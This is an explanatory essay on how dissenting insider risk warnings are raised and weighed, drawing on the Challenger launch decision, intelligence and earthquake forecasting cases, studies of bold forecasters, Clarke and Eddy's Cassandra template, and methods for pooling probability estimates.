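# Dissenting risk warnings from insiders: how they are drawn out, judged against the consensus and acted on

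## What is a dissenting insider warning, and what does it dissent from?

A dissenting insider warning is a statement, by someone who works in or for an organisation, that a danger is materially larger than the organisation or its advisers say. Engineers, intelligence analysts and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have given such warnings. They are hard to judge because the insider may have seen evidence that outsiders have not, and may still be wrong.

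One of the best documented cases is that of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after NASA launched it on 28 January 1986. All seven crew members died. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, questioned the engineers and managers who had argued about the launch the night before, and its 1986 report traces the warning almost hour by hour.

### The night before the Challenger launch

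The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between segments. At ignition the pressure pulled the metal surfaces of a joint slightly apart, and the O-rings had a fraction of a second to close the gap. Since December 1982 NASA had classed these seals as "Criticality 1", its term for a part without a backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. The Presidential Commission traced the loss of Challenger to the seals of one joint in the right-hand booster.

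Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had reason to think that cold made the rubber slower to spring back. In January 1985 a shuttle had flown with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch yet, and hot gas had blown past the first ring in joints on both boosters. Thiokol's engineers then squeezed O-rings between metal plates and drew the plates apart roughly as a joint opens in flight. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, that a joint could fail and that people would die if it did. That October Robert Ebeling, a manager on the booster motor, wrote "HELP!" at the start of a report.

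On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned hour of launch. Thiokol's engineers met that afternoon, and in the evening they joined a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Lund presented their conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the coldest they had been on any previous flight. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, backed him.

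George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, replied that he was appalled, but said he would not recommend a launch over the contractor's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, thought the data did not weaken the existing case for flying, and he objected to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about thirty. During the break, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again, with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision among themselves, and at about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. When Marshall's shuttle manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked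 whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

Lund testified that in an ordinary review Thiokol had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night his side slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied telling anyone to reconsider, but Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Commission that NASA had asked for a reassessment. On either account, the engineers learned nothing new about cold rubber in that half hour. The managers brought up an older test in which a ring with a deep cut in it had still sealed, but this bears on how much erosion a ring survives and only indirectly on how fast it moves.

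The objection also did not reach the people who made the final decision. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, both testified that they had not known of it. Mulloy phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to discuss the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings because he considered the question settled at his own level. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought of inviting a safety representative to the teleconference.

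### How the data weakened the engineers' case

Marshall's side had asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern. He said he could not, and that he knew only that conditions were moving "away from goodness". Someone on the line then pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, which made temperature seem an unlikely cause.

The comparison was a bad one, as the Presidential Commission later showed. The managers had looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, and those flights lay scattered between 53°F and 75°F without any obvious pattern. The pattern appears once the undamaged flights go in:

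| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or warmer | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or colder | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest of the 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage. Neither NASA nor Thiokol did this analysis before the launch.

Edward Tufte, who writes on the graphic display of data, blamed the engineers for not showing the danger in their charts. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), in *Representation and Misrepresentation*, disagreed and defended the engineers' conduct. They have a point: Boisjoly had been asking for more data on the rubber since the previous October, and "we have never flown in such cold" is a sound reason to wait. Even the complete table would have left much to judgement, since damage to a ring is not the same as the loss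 of a shuttle and no flight had taken place below 53°F. Still, people who receive a warning see only the argument for it, which can be bad even when the warning is right. The flight history would have supported a much stronger argument than the one Marshall heard.

### The terms

An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with access to evidence that outsiders lack. The Thiokol engineers were insiders because they had access to the blackened grease and the test results. Their recommendation was a dissenting warning, a statement that a risk is materially larger than the relevant group's stated view. An insider's statement can easily fall short of this. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, the contractor for the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. Rockwell's division president believed that his company had advised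 against launching. Aldrich understood Rockwell to be mentioning a small extra risk that it could not quantify, and went ahead. The Presidential Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and could not conclude that the company had recommended against launching.

A consensus forecast is a group's summary estimate of a risk, and it means little unless the group is named. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, collected estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 and management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

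Choosing between such numbers requires a base rate, which is how often the danger is real among comparable cases before anyone takes the warning into account. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care could bring the rate a little under 1 in 100. Mulloy used a different set of cases when he said that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing launch rules. Those flights are too few to show which of the two estimates is right, because even if the true risk were 1 in 100 per flight, there would be a 79 per cent chance of 24 flights without a loss.

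A safety claim is an organisation's statement that a risk is acceptably low, together with the argument behind it. Thiokol's final recommendation to launch was a safety claim. Its managers had agreed that the first ring could withstand three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the second ring would seal if the first failed. Feynman disputed the first argument because Thiokol had not designed the rings to erode at all, so erosion a third of the way to failure was evidence of a fault. A crack a third of the way through a bridge beam likewise does not show that the beam has a threefold safety margin. The second argument was hard to reconcile with NASA's own classification of the seal as a part without a backup.

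The two remaining kinds of error are the false alarm, a warning with no real danger behind it, and the miss, a real danger on which nobody acted. Challenger was a miss even though a dozen or so people had seen the danger, because the definition depends on whether anyone acted. The ice warning is harder to classify. The ice played no part in the accident, yet the Presidential Commission called the decision to launch in those conditions questionable. Rockwell's chief analyst had thought serious damage unlikely. When somebody warns of an unlikely event and it does not happen, that one outcome cannot show whether the warning was a false alarm.

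### Four ways of raising the alarm

Before the launch, the Thiokol engineers made only internal objections, meaning that they disagreed through the ordinary chain of command, in memoranda and meetings, with people who already had access to the evidence. Boisjoly stopped there on principle. He told the commissioners that managers were entitled to hear an engineer out and then decide, and that he saw no point in going further. McDonald also objected internally, but he went on arguing with the NASA managers beside him after the decision, until they told him it was not his concern.

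A report under a whistleblowing policy goes instead to a recipient named in the policy, such as a compliance office, a board member or an outside authority. The employee can bypass the manager whose judgement is in question and still use a channel the organisation has approved. If Thiokol's engineers had had such a route to Aldrich that night, the men who thought the issue was closed could not have kept it from him.

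A person who resigns with a public statement takes the warning outside the organisation. Giving up the job is some evidence of sincerity, but it also ends the person's access to whatever the organisation learns next. Unless the statement contains evidence, outsiders have little more to examine than one person's conclusion. In an unauthorised disclosure, someone passes confidential documents or findings to a journalist, an official or the public. The recipients may be able to check the evidence themselves, but the disclosure breaks a duty of confidence. A person can disclose without resigning, and many people who resign publicly disclose nothing confidential.

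Failing to distinguish the four leads to mistakes. Someone who treats every critical resignation as a leak will look for a breach where there was none. An outsider who hears no public warning may infer that staff are content, when they have in fact objected in writing internally. For example, the public had seen neither Boisjoly's memorandum nor Ebeling's before 28 January 1986.

### Three different consensuses

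When an AI researcher warns of catastrophe, people tend to ask how far the warning departs from "the consensus", which can mean at least three things. It can mean the company's official risk rating, which is its published judgement of how dangerous a system is. It can also mean the median probability estimate from a panel of expert forecasters, or the private view of colleagues, which usually isn't written down.

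The shuttle estimates show how far management's view can differ from that of its engineers. An engineer who put the chance of failure at 1 in 100 contradicted management by a factor of a thousand but agreed with colleagues. Some groups of engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, Feynman recorded estimates of 1 in 10,000 from the manufacturer's engineers and 1 in 300 from Marshall's. The account passed upward on the night of 27 January was simpler. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, testified that Reinartz had described a unanimous position between Thiokol and Marshall. Lucas said he would have objected had he known that nearly all the Thiokol engineers opposed the flight.

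An AI warning can likewise contradict the official rating and the panel median while matching what colleagues think. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, said Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, wrote that concern generally rises with seniority. Two people who chose to post in public may not represent the staff, and colleagues who share the same evidence and outlook can make the same error. Still, their agreement makes it hard to dismiss the warning as one person's eccentricity.

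Some apparent contradictions are not real, because the three consensuses often address different questions. A risk rating may cover one model, with its safeguards in place, over the months when customers use it. A panel may forecast the state of the world in 2050 or 2100. The researchers Axios quoted were thinking of systems that do not yet exist, and a person can believe both that today's model is safe enough to release and that its successors may be lethal. A median can also hide the fact that others share a dissenter's view. If nine members of a panel say 1 per cent and two say 20 per cent, the median is 1 per cent.

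Once the person who receives a warning knows whose estimate it disputes, and about what, they have to judge whether it is likely to be right and whether it is worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. A small chance of a very large loss can justify a modest precaution. Marshall's managers asked Boisjoly only whether he was right, and they wanted proof. Feynman told him at the hearings that he could never have proved the seals would fail in the cold, because five of them held on the day of the launch. Thiokol had suggested a modest precaution in the first call on 27 January, which was to wait until noon or the afternoon to launch.

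## How can a sound lone warning be told from a false alarm?

People remember the engineers who objected to the Challenger launch because the shuttle broke up. Had the seals held, their memos would look like ordinary over-caution, and hardly anybody would have read them. Famous cases therefore leave out most false alarms, which makes it harder to learn from them what a sound warning looks like. Many feature a stubborn expert and a dismissive manager, but both may be just as common in the forgotten cases where nothing happened.

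### One hit and two false alarms

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Most judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disagreed, writing that the activities it had seen did not add up to a compelling case. Much of the argument concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to import. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The bureau sided with specialists at the Department of Energy, who thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for artillery rockets. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it.

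The bureau's analysts thought a danger was smaller than their colleagues did, which is the opposite of a dissenting warning, but their dissent is still the standard example of a lone voice that was right. The bureau was less successful than its reputation suggests. It believed that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to acquire nuclear-related capabilities, and it went along with the majority's view that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong.

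Iben Browning, an American business consultant with a doctorate in the life sciences, predicted a 50 per cent chance of a roughly magnitude 7 earthquake in the New Madrid seismic zone, in the Mississippi valley, within a few days of 3 December 1990. He argued that the pull of the sun and moon would peak then and could set off a fault that was ready to slip. A working group of earthquake scientists examined his method and found it no better than guessing. Many schools in the region closed anyway, and reporters gathered in the town of New Madrid, but the earthquake did not happen. People had believed Browning partly because he was said to have predicted the 1989 earthquake near San Francisco. The working group found that he had forecast only several large earthquakes around the world, which was likely to come true because more than a hundred of magnitude 6 or above occur every year.

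Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at the Gran Sasso physics laboratory in central Italy, is harder to dismiss. He had built his own detectors for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, and believed that a surge of it meant an earthquake was coming. On 29 March 2009, after months of small tremors in the area, he telephoned the mayor of Sulmona and told him to expect a damaging earthquake within a day. Vans with loudspeakers drove around the town to warn people. No earthquake came, and the authorities reported Giuliani to the police for causing alarm. On 6 April, eight days after his call, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck L'Aquila, about 55 kilometres north-west of Sulmona, and killed 309 people.

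Newspapers around the world then described Giuliani as the man who had predicted the disaster, but his public warning had named the wrong town and the wrong day. If officials had acted on it, they would have evacuated Sulmona a week before the earthquake, and some of its people might have gone to stay in L'Aquila. He later said that his instruments had shown another surge the evening before the earthquake and that he had warned friends and relatives. An international commission of earthquake scientists interviewed him and concluded that he had made no valid prediction of the main shock.

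The seismologists who had not sounded an alarm fared worse at first. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Three years later, the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use the case in *Forecaster's Dilemma* to illustrate that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, the forecaster who always predicts catastrophe will look best.

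They demonstrate this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes that vary around zero on a bell curve. One forecaster makes the best possible use of the information available in advance. A second, the "extremist", has the same information but always adds 2.5 to the forecast, a huge exaggeration on this scale. Across all outcomes, the extremist's mean squared error is about ten times as large, at 6.96 against 0.67. Across only the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the extremist's error is smaller, at 1.61 against 2.12. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that a forecaster who understands this has a reason to exaggerate, because nobody checks the forecast when the disaster doesn't happen.

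### What a warning does to the odds

A fair assessment has to count the warnings that came to nothing along with the hits. Suppose that in some field the danger is real in 2 per cent of cases, which is the base rate. When the danger is real, a particular well-placed person warns of it 60 per cent of the time. When there is no danger, the same person warns anyway 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such cases the numbers work out like this:

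| | Danger real | No danger | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person warns | 12 | 49 | 61 |
| The person does not warn | 8 | 931 | 939 |
| All cases | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 61 warnings, 12 are right, so a given warning has about a 20 per cent chance of being right, even though the person is an excellent judge by most standards. This is because safe cases are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more false warnings than the real dangers produce correct ones.

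But 20 per cent is also ten times the base rate. The likelihood ratio measures how far a warning should shift a belief. It is the probability of the evidence if the danger is real, divided by its probability if the danger is not. Here it is 60 divided by 5, or 12, so the warning raises the odds on the danger from 1:49 to 12:49. Before the warning, a precaution that would fully prevent the harm was worth taking only if it cost less than a fiftieth of the loss. After the warning, it is worth taking at up to a fifth of the loss. It is therefore a poor reason to ignore a warning that it is probably wrong, though even a tenfold rise in the probability of danger may not justify evacuating a city.

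The 5 per cent false-alarm rate matters most in this calculation, and it is usually unknown. If the person raises false alarms in only 1 per cent of safe cases, a warning is right 55 per cent of the time. If they do so in 20 per cent, it is right only 6 per cent of the time. An organisation could estimate the rate by keeping a list of every alarm its staff raised, including the ones that came to nothing. Newspaper archives and accident inquiries cannot be used for this, because they mostly record warnings that preceded an accident.

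The number of people who could have raised an alarm also matters. A reader of The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* remarked that he could start a blog for every major city, forecast an economic collapse in each, and be right about a few of them. The same thing can happen without trickery. Suppose 50 employees each have the error rates above and err independently of one another. When there is no danger, the chance that at least one of them sounds an alarm is 92 per cent. When the danger is real, it is practically certain. So learning only that someone among the 50 has warned of disaster raises the probability of danger from 2 per cent to about 2.2 per cent. To learn more, a listener has to know how many people could have warned but didn't, or look at the content of the warning.

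### Bold forecasters and bold forecasts

Having correctly predicted the last disaster may not make someone's next warning more credible. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of bad judgement.

Denrell and Fang took their field data from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, who forecast figures such as interest rates and inflation. They compared each economist's accuracy on extreme outcomes with that economist's accuracy over all forecasts. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the economists who had made correct forecasts against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long run, and the cautious, little-known ones did best. Denrell said in a Harvard Business Review interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just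 Lucky* (2013), that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst overall record. One economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly forecast high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for jeans at $250 a pair. In the two previous rounds he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Denrell and Fang argue that some people overreact to what they see, an explanation they set out in a formal model and tested in two laboratory experiments. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the information seldom predicts one, while a forecaster who trusts a hunch often does. Suppose outcomes vary around a consensus of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each forecaster sees a hint equal to the outcome plus an error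 of the same typical size. A careful forecaster halves the hint, because half of its variation is noise, while a reckless one reports it unchanged. If the outcome is 2.3, far above the consensus, the reckless forecaster has about a 62 per cent chance of having predicted 2 or more, compared with under 5 per cent for the careful one. Most of the people who predicted a shock will therefore be reckless, unless careful forecasters greatly outnumber them. Yet over all outcomes, the reckless forecaster's mean squared error is twice as large.

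The field evidence is thin. A critic on the site Daily Speculations objected that the data ran only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 and asked why Denrell and Fang had not used a longer period. The complaint is fair, since three years of forecasts contain few extreme outcomes. It does not undermine the theoretical point, which assumes only that forecasters differ in how strongly they react and that extreme outcomes are rare. But three years of data are not enough to support Denrell's stronger remark that successful bold predictions do not signal competence "at all".

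Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, seem to find the opposite. They studied American stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings, using data from 1989 to 1998. They called a new forecast bold if it was above both the analyst's own previous forecast and the current consensus, or below both. They classed the rest as herding, because an analyst who moves towards the consensus may simply be following it. The bold forecasts were more accurate. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a large brokerage, and less likely if they covered many industries. Clement and Tse argue that bold forecasts are more accurate because they contain more of what the analyst privately knows.

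The two results answer different questions. Denrell and Fang started from forecasters who had made successful extreme calls and asked how good they were in general. Clement and Tse classified forecasts by where they stood when issued, before the earnings were known. Lerch and colleagues show that sorting cases by outcome, unlike sorting them by forecast, makes a bad forecaster look good. The forecasts also differ in their distance from the consensus and in the information behind them. Clement and Tse can class a forecast as bold when it is only a few cents from the consensus, and an analyst who follows one company closely may have learned something new about it. The economists in the *Wall Street Journal* survey were mostly looking at the same public statistics, so a forecast far from the rest was more likely to reflect a strong reaction than better information.

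A departure from the consensus is therefore a good sign when new information caused it, but a spectacular past success is weak evidence that it did. A third study, *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (Ban and Mansour, 2018), examined earnings forecasts from 2010 to 2016 for the companies in two American share indices, the S&P 500 and the NASDAQ-100. Giving better analysts more weight improved accuracy over the simple average by only 3 per cent for the first index and 5 per cent for the second. Correcting each analyst's habitual error about each company improved it by 15 and 22 per cent respectively. Analysts differed little in skill, but some were consistently too pessimistic or too optimistic about a particular company. By analogy, it may be more useful to ask whether a warner always leans the same way than how clever the warner is. An objection to a product launch deserves more attention when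 it comes from an employee who approved the last ten launches than from one who has called every launch reckless.

### Clarke and Eddy's template

The best-known attempt to identify sound warnings in advance is *Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, which focuses on the person giving the warning. Clarke was the White House's counter-terrorism chief before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had pressed for action against al-Qaeda. Eddy is a former National Security Council official. They describe experts who foresaw disasters but could not get anyone to act, and call them Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. The past cases include Ivor van Heerden, who modelled the flooding of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina, and Harry Markopolos, who repeatedly told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the financier Bernard Madoff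 was running a fraud.

From these cases Clarke and Eddy derived a template with four components and 24 factors. The person who applies it goes through the following questions:

| Component | Factor | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | Response availability | Could anyone do something about the problem? |
| | Initial occurrence syndrome | Do people doubt it because it has never happened before? |
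| | Erroneous consensus | Do experts wrongly agree that the risk is low? |
| | Magnitude overload | Is the problem so large that it overwhelms people? |
| | Outlandishness | Does it sound like science fiction? |
| | Invisible obvious | Do people overlook it because it is too obvious? |
| The decision makers | Diffusion of responsibility | Is it unclear whose job it is to act? |
| | Agenda inertia | Are they absorbed in plans they already have? |
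| | Complexity mismatch | Do they lack the expertise to follow the argument? |
| | Ideological response rejection | Do they object in principle to the only available remedy? |
| | Profiles in cowardice | Are they afraid of looking foolish if nothing happens? |
| | Satisficing | Do they take a token step and move on? |
| | Inability to discern the unusual | Do they fail to notice which warning is different? |
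| The warner | Proven technical expert | Do others in the field recognise the person's expertise? |
| | Off-putting personality | Does the person irritate people? |
| | Data driven | Did data lead the person to the conclusion? |
| | Orthogonal thinker | Does the person approach the problem from an unusual angle? |
| | Questioner | Does the person doubt what colleagues take for granted? |
| | Sense of personal responsibility | Does the person feel obliged to act? |
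| | High anxiety | Is the person by nature alert to threats? |
| The critics | Scientific reticence | Do they hold out for a certainty that will come too late? |
| | Personal or professional investment | Would they lose something if the warning were right? |
| | Non-expert rejection | Do they lack relevant expertise? |
| | "Now is not the time" fallacy | Do they accept the problem but put off the response? |

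The result, called the "Cassandra coefficient", is a set of four ratings, with no weights and no formula for combining them into a number. According to a review in The Washington Times (2017), the user rates each of the four components as high, medium, low or absent, with the factors as a guide. Clarke told Big Think, a video site, that the warner is probably the most important component. He said typical Cassandras are internationally recognised experts who have never predicted a disaster before and who often run the programme that collects the data. They become more strident as people ignore them. He also wants to know whether critics can point to an error in the data or merely reject the conclusion.

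Clarke told Big Think that after almost every great disaster an investigation turned up an expert who had predicted it, and that he and Eddy then studied seven people who had been right. Studying only these cases can show what ignored true warnings have in common, but not that false warnings lack the same features. That would take a control group of experts who were just as qualified, insistent and unpopular, but whose predicted disasters never came. The book does mention some failed predictions, such as the mass famines that writers on overpopulation expected from the 1970s. But Bayesian Investor's *Book review* criticizes it for giving them little attention and offering unclear help in avoiding similar mistakes.

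The same reviewer pointed to a comparison in the book that could have served as a small control. Many people apparently warned that Japan's tsunami defences were too low, and one of them persuaded a nuclear plant's operators to build adequate protection. The reviewer looked for what set him apart and found only a hint that he had been more confident, or perhaps louder.

Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst and one of the book's Cassandras, is another example. She became famous for warning in 2007 that Citigroup was in trouble. In December 2010 she said on television that there could be 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and counties within a year, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Nothing on that scale happened. A 2011 *New York Times* headline, reproduced by Lerch and colleagues, described her as "a seer on banks". She would have scored at least as well on the template's factors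 the second time, because she was by then a proven expert. Her record fits Denrell and Fang's account better than Clarke and Eddy's.

A second weakness is that many of the 24 factors have no bearing on whether a warning is true. Clarke says that people giggle when he asks them about asteroids hitting the Earth. Their giggling explains why nobody prepares, but it is not evidence about how likely an impact is. Diffuse responsibility, a crowded agenda and timid officials are about as likely to be present whether or not the danger is real, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The list mixes the question of whether decision makers will ignore a warning with the question of whether they should. The factors that bear on truth are mainly the warner's expertise and data and the critics' failure to find a mistake.

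Rating the factors also involves hindsight, because nobody can tick "erroneous consensus" without already knowing that the consensus is wrong. Dale Peterson and Joe Weiss, two specialists in the security of industrial control systems, assessed 17 of the factors for the same danger, a catastrophic cyber-attack on plants and power grids. Their answers, which Weiss published in his column for the trade magazine Control Global, matched on only four. Peterson declined to rate one factor, and Weiss gave the higher rating on the other twelve, including erroneous consensus, which he rated high and Peterson rated low. Weiss is one of the present-day Cassandras in the book, so he was in part assessing his own warning. The meaning of a factor can also vary. Clarke uses "scientific reticence" for critics who will not draw a conclusion before the evidence is complete, while Garber (2017), reviewing the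 book in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, applied it to a warner who rushes ahead with incomplete data.

The investor tried the template on Madoff, one of the cases from which Clarke and Eddy had built it. He scored the warner high, the decision makers moderate, and both the warning and the critics low. He concluded that the advice would have led him to give the warnings about Madoff a fairly low priority. Another user might well have scored the case differently, but if a competent user can underrate the warning in one of the method's own examples, the method is unlikely to do well on new cases.

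Clarke and Eddy have a reasonable defence. As Garber reports, they say that they are not offering a formula and that an analyst must use subjective judgement. They want a White House office to look for neglected warnings and examine them, which costs far less than an evacuation. On the earlier figures, a one in five chance of being right is ample reason to spend a few weeks checking. The template could also serve, as Peterson suggested, as a list of bad reasons for ignoring someone. The investor, despite his criticism, thought such an office cheap enough to be worth a try. In the second half of the book, Clarke and Eddy also named dangers that had not yet struck, so their judgement can be tested against later events. One was a severe pandemic, and Covid-19 arrived within three years. That counts only slightly in their favour, because many public health experts also expected a pandemic and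 the warning was hardly a lone dissent.

The strength of this defence depends on how many warnings would qualify. The investor, who chooses companies for a living, wrote that thousands of people as competent as the book's banking Cassandra are warning about one firm or another. An office that had to investigate all their warnings would soon need a better way to choose among them.

### Tests that do not depend on personality

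A feature helps to tell sound warnings from false alarms only if it is more common in sound warnings. Six questions identify such features better than questions about the warner's temperament do. Nobody has measured the six questions' error rates, so the case for them also rests on argument. But a listener can ask all six before the outcome is known, and a warner doesn't need charm to answer them.

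The first question is what evidence the warner has seen that the people who disagree have not. The Department of Energy's specialists had firsthand knowledge of centrifuges, and most of the analysts who outvoted them did not. Browning, by contrast, worked from tidal calculations that any astronomer could have made. If the warner and the critics have all seen the same material, they disagree about how to interpret it, and the critics should give less weight to the warner's word alone.

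A warning should also come with a mechanism, a chain of steps from cause to harm that other people can check. Specialists could check the rocket explanation for Iraq's tubes by comparing the tubes' dimensions and metal with those of rockets Iraq already had. Browning's mechanism was wrong but still useful, because the working group could compare tidal peaks with the dates of past earthquakes and reject the forecast weeks before the predicted day. Giuliani's mechanism was weaker, since decades of research had found no dependable link between radon and the timing of earthquakes. A bad mechanism removes the warner's reason for believing in the danger, but it does not prove that the danger is unreal.

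Specificity means saying what will happen, where, by when and with what probability. It lets the listener learn from the outcome, but it doesn't make a warning more likely to be right, and adding details usually makes a claim less probable. "Several large earthquakes around the world" would have come true whatever Browning knew, so its success was not evidence for his method. "A damaging earthquake in Sulmona within a day" could have been powerful evidence for radon forecasting if it had come true, and its failure counted against the method. Even with a specific forecast, a quiet December could not refute Browning by itself, because he had put the probability of an earthquake at only 50 per cent. The stronger case against him was that he had no good reason for so high a figure. Earthquakes of that size strike the New Madrid zone perhaps once a century, which makes the chance for any given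 five days about 1 in 7,000.

Another test is whether the warner can say what would change their mind. Clarke's favourite test is a version of this. He said at a public event, as MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* reports, that Cassandras hand their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong. The offer is most useful when the warner names in advance an observation that would prove the warning wrong. This can be difficult for dangers that nobody can stage as an experiment. The climate scientist James Hansen, whom Clarke and Eddy count as a present-day Cassandra, told them that he would have to melt Greenland to satisfy his critics' idea of the scientific method. But there are usually earlier signs. At the same event Clarke said the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. Someone who believes that should be able to name a rate of rise in the 2030s so slow that they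 would give up the forecast. A warner who can't name such an observation may still be right, but then listeners cannot learn from evidence which warners to stop believing.

When several people give the same warning, the listener needs to know whether they reached it independently. In the earlier example, one warning raised the probability from 2 to 20 per cent. A second warning from an equally good judge, working from different evidence and making unrelated errors, would raise it to 75 per cent. If the second person had only read the first one's memorandum and been convinced by it, the probability would stay near 20 per cent, apart from whatever that person's scrutiny was worth. Most real cases fall between these two. The listener also needs to know whether the colleagues who say that all is well reached that view independently.

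Finally, it helps to know what the person has lost or gained by giving the warning. A sacrifice, such as the valuable shares that some AI employees have put at risk to speak, is evidence of sincerity and only indirectly of accuracy. Giuliani persisted after a police complaint and seems to have been sincere. Rewards matter too, because they can raise the rate of false alarms. Browning advised businesses for a living, and publicity is useful to a consultant. Whitney's reputation rested on a bold prediction that had come true, which gave her a reason to make another. The people who reject a warning also have a stake in whether it is believed. Thiokol's managers had a large customer to keep when they overruled their engineers. A listener who discounts a warning because the warner is self-interested has to discount the reassurance for the same reason.

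## How much should one dissenting estimate move the group's forecast?

A warning that survives such questions must still be weighed against the other estimates. Suppose a company asks ten reviewers how likely a new system is to cause a serious accident. Nine say 1 per cent, and the tenth, an insider who helped to run the safety tests, says 30 per cent. The company has to pool these forecasts, which means combining them into a single probability. How far the insider's estimate moves the result depends on the pooling method, and every method relies on an assumption about how much evidence the ten reviewers share.

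| Method | Formula | Result | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle of the ranked forecasts | 1% | The outlier is probably a mistake |
| Geometric mean of odds | (o₁ × o₂ × … × o₁₀)^(1/10), where o = p / (1 − p) | 1.4% | The reviewers' evidence largely overlaps |
| Plain average | (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) / 10 | 3.9% | One reviewer has the right picture, and each is equally likely to be that person |

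The median would be 1 per cent whether the insider said 2 per cent or 99 per cent, because it ignores how far the insider is from the others. That is sensible if all ten people are reading the same instrument and one has misread it. Satopää and Ungar (2015) point out in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that medians and averages remove such errors but do not combine the information that different people hold.

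Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99 and 30 per cent is 3 to 7. Multiplying all ten odds together and taking the tenth root gives odds of 0.0147, or a probability of about 1.4 per cent. Neyman (2024) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, that on a logarithmic scale a person's odds are the starting odds plus the strength of the evidence they have seen. Averaging on this scale therefore gives the belief of an imaginary expert with evidence of average strength.

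The geometric mean also gives very low probabilities a lot of weight. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and another under the second. Each gives the bed they checked a 0.04 per cent chance and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The plain average leaves the third bed at about 50 per cent, while the geometric mean raises it to about 95 per cent, which is far more reasonable given that both experts had looked. But if one of the nine reviewers says "one in a million" without checking anything, the geometric mean falls from 1.4 to 0.6 per cent, which more than cancels the insider's effect, while the plain average falls only from 3.9 to 3.8 per cent.

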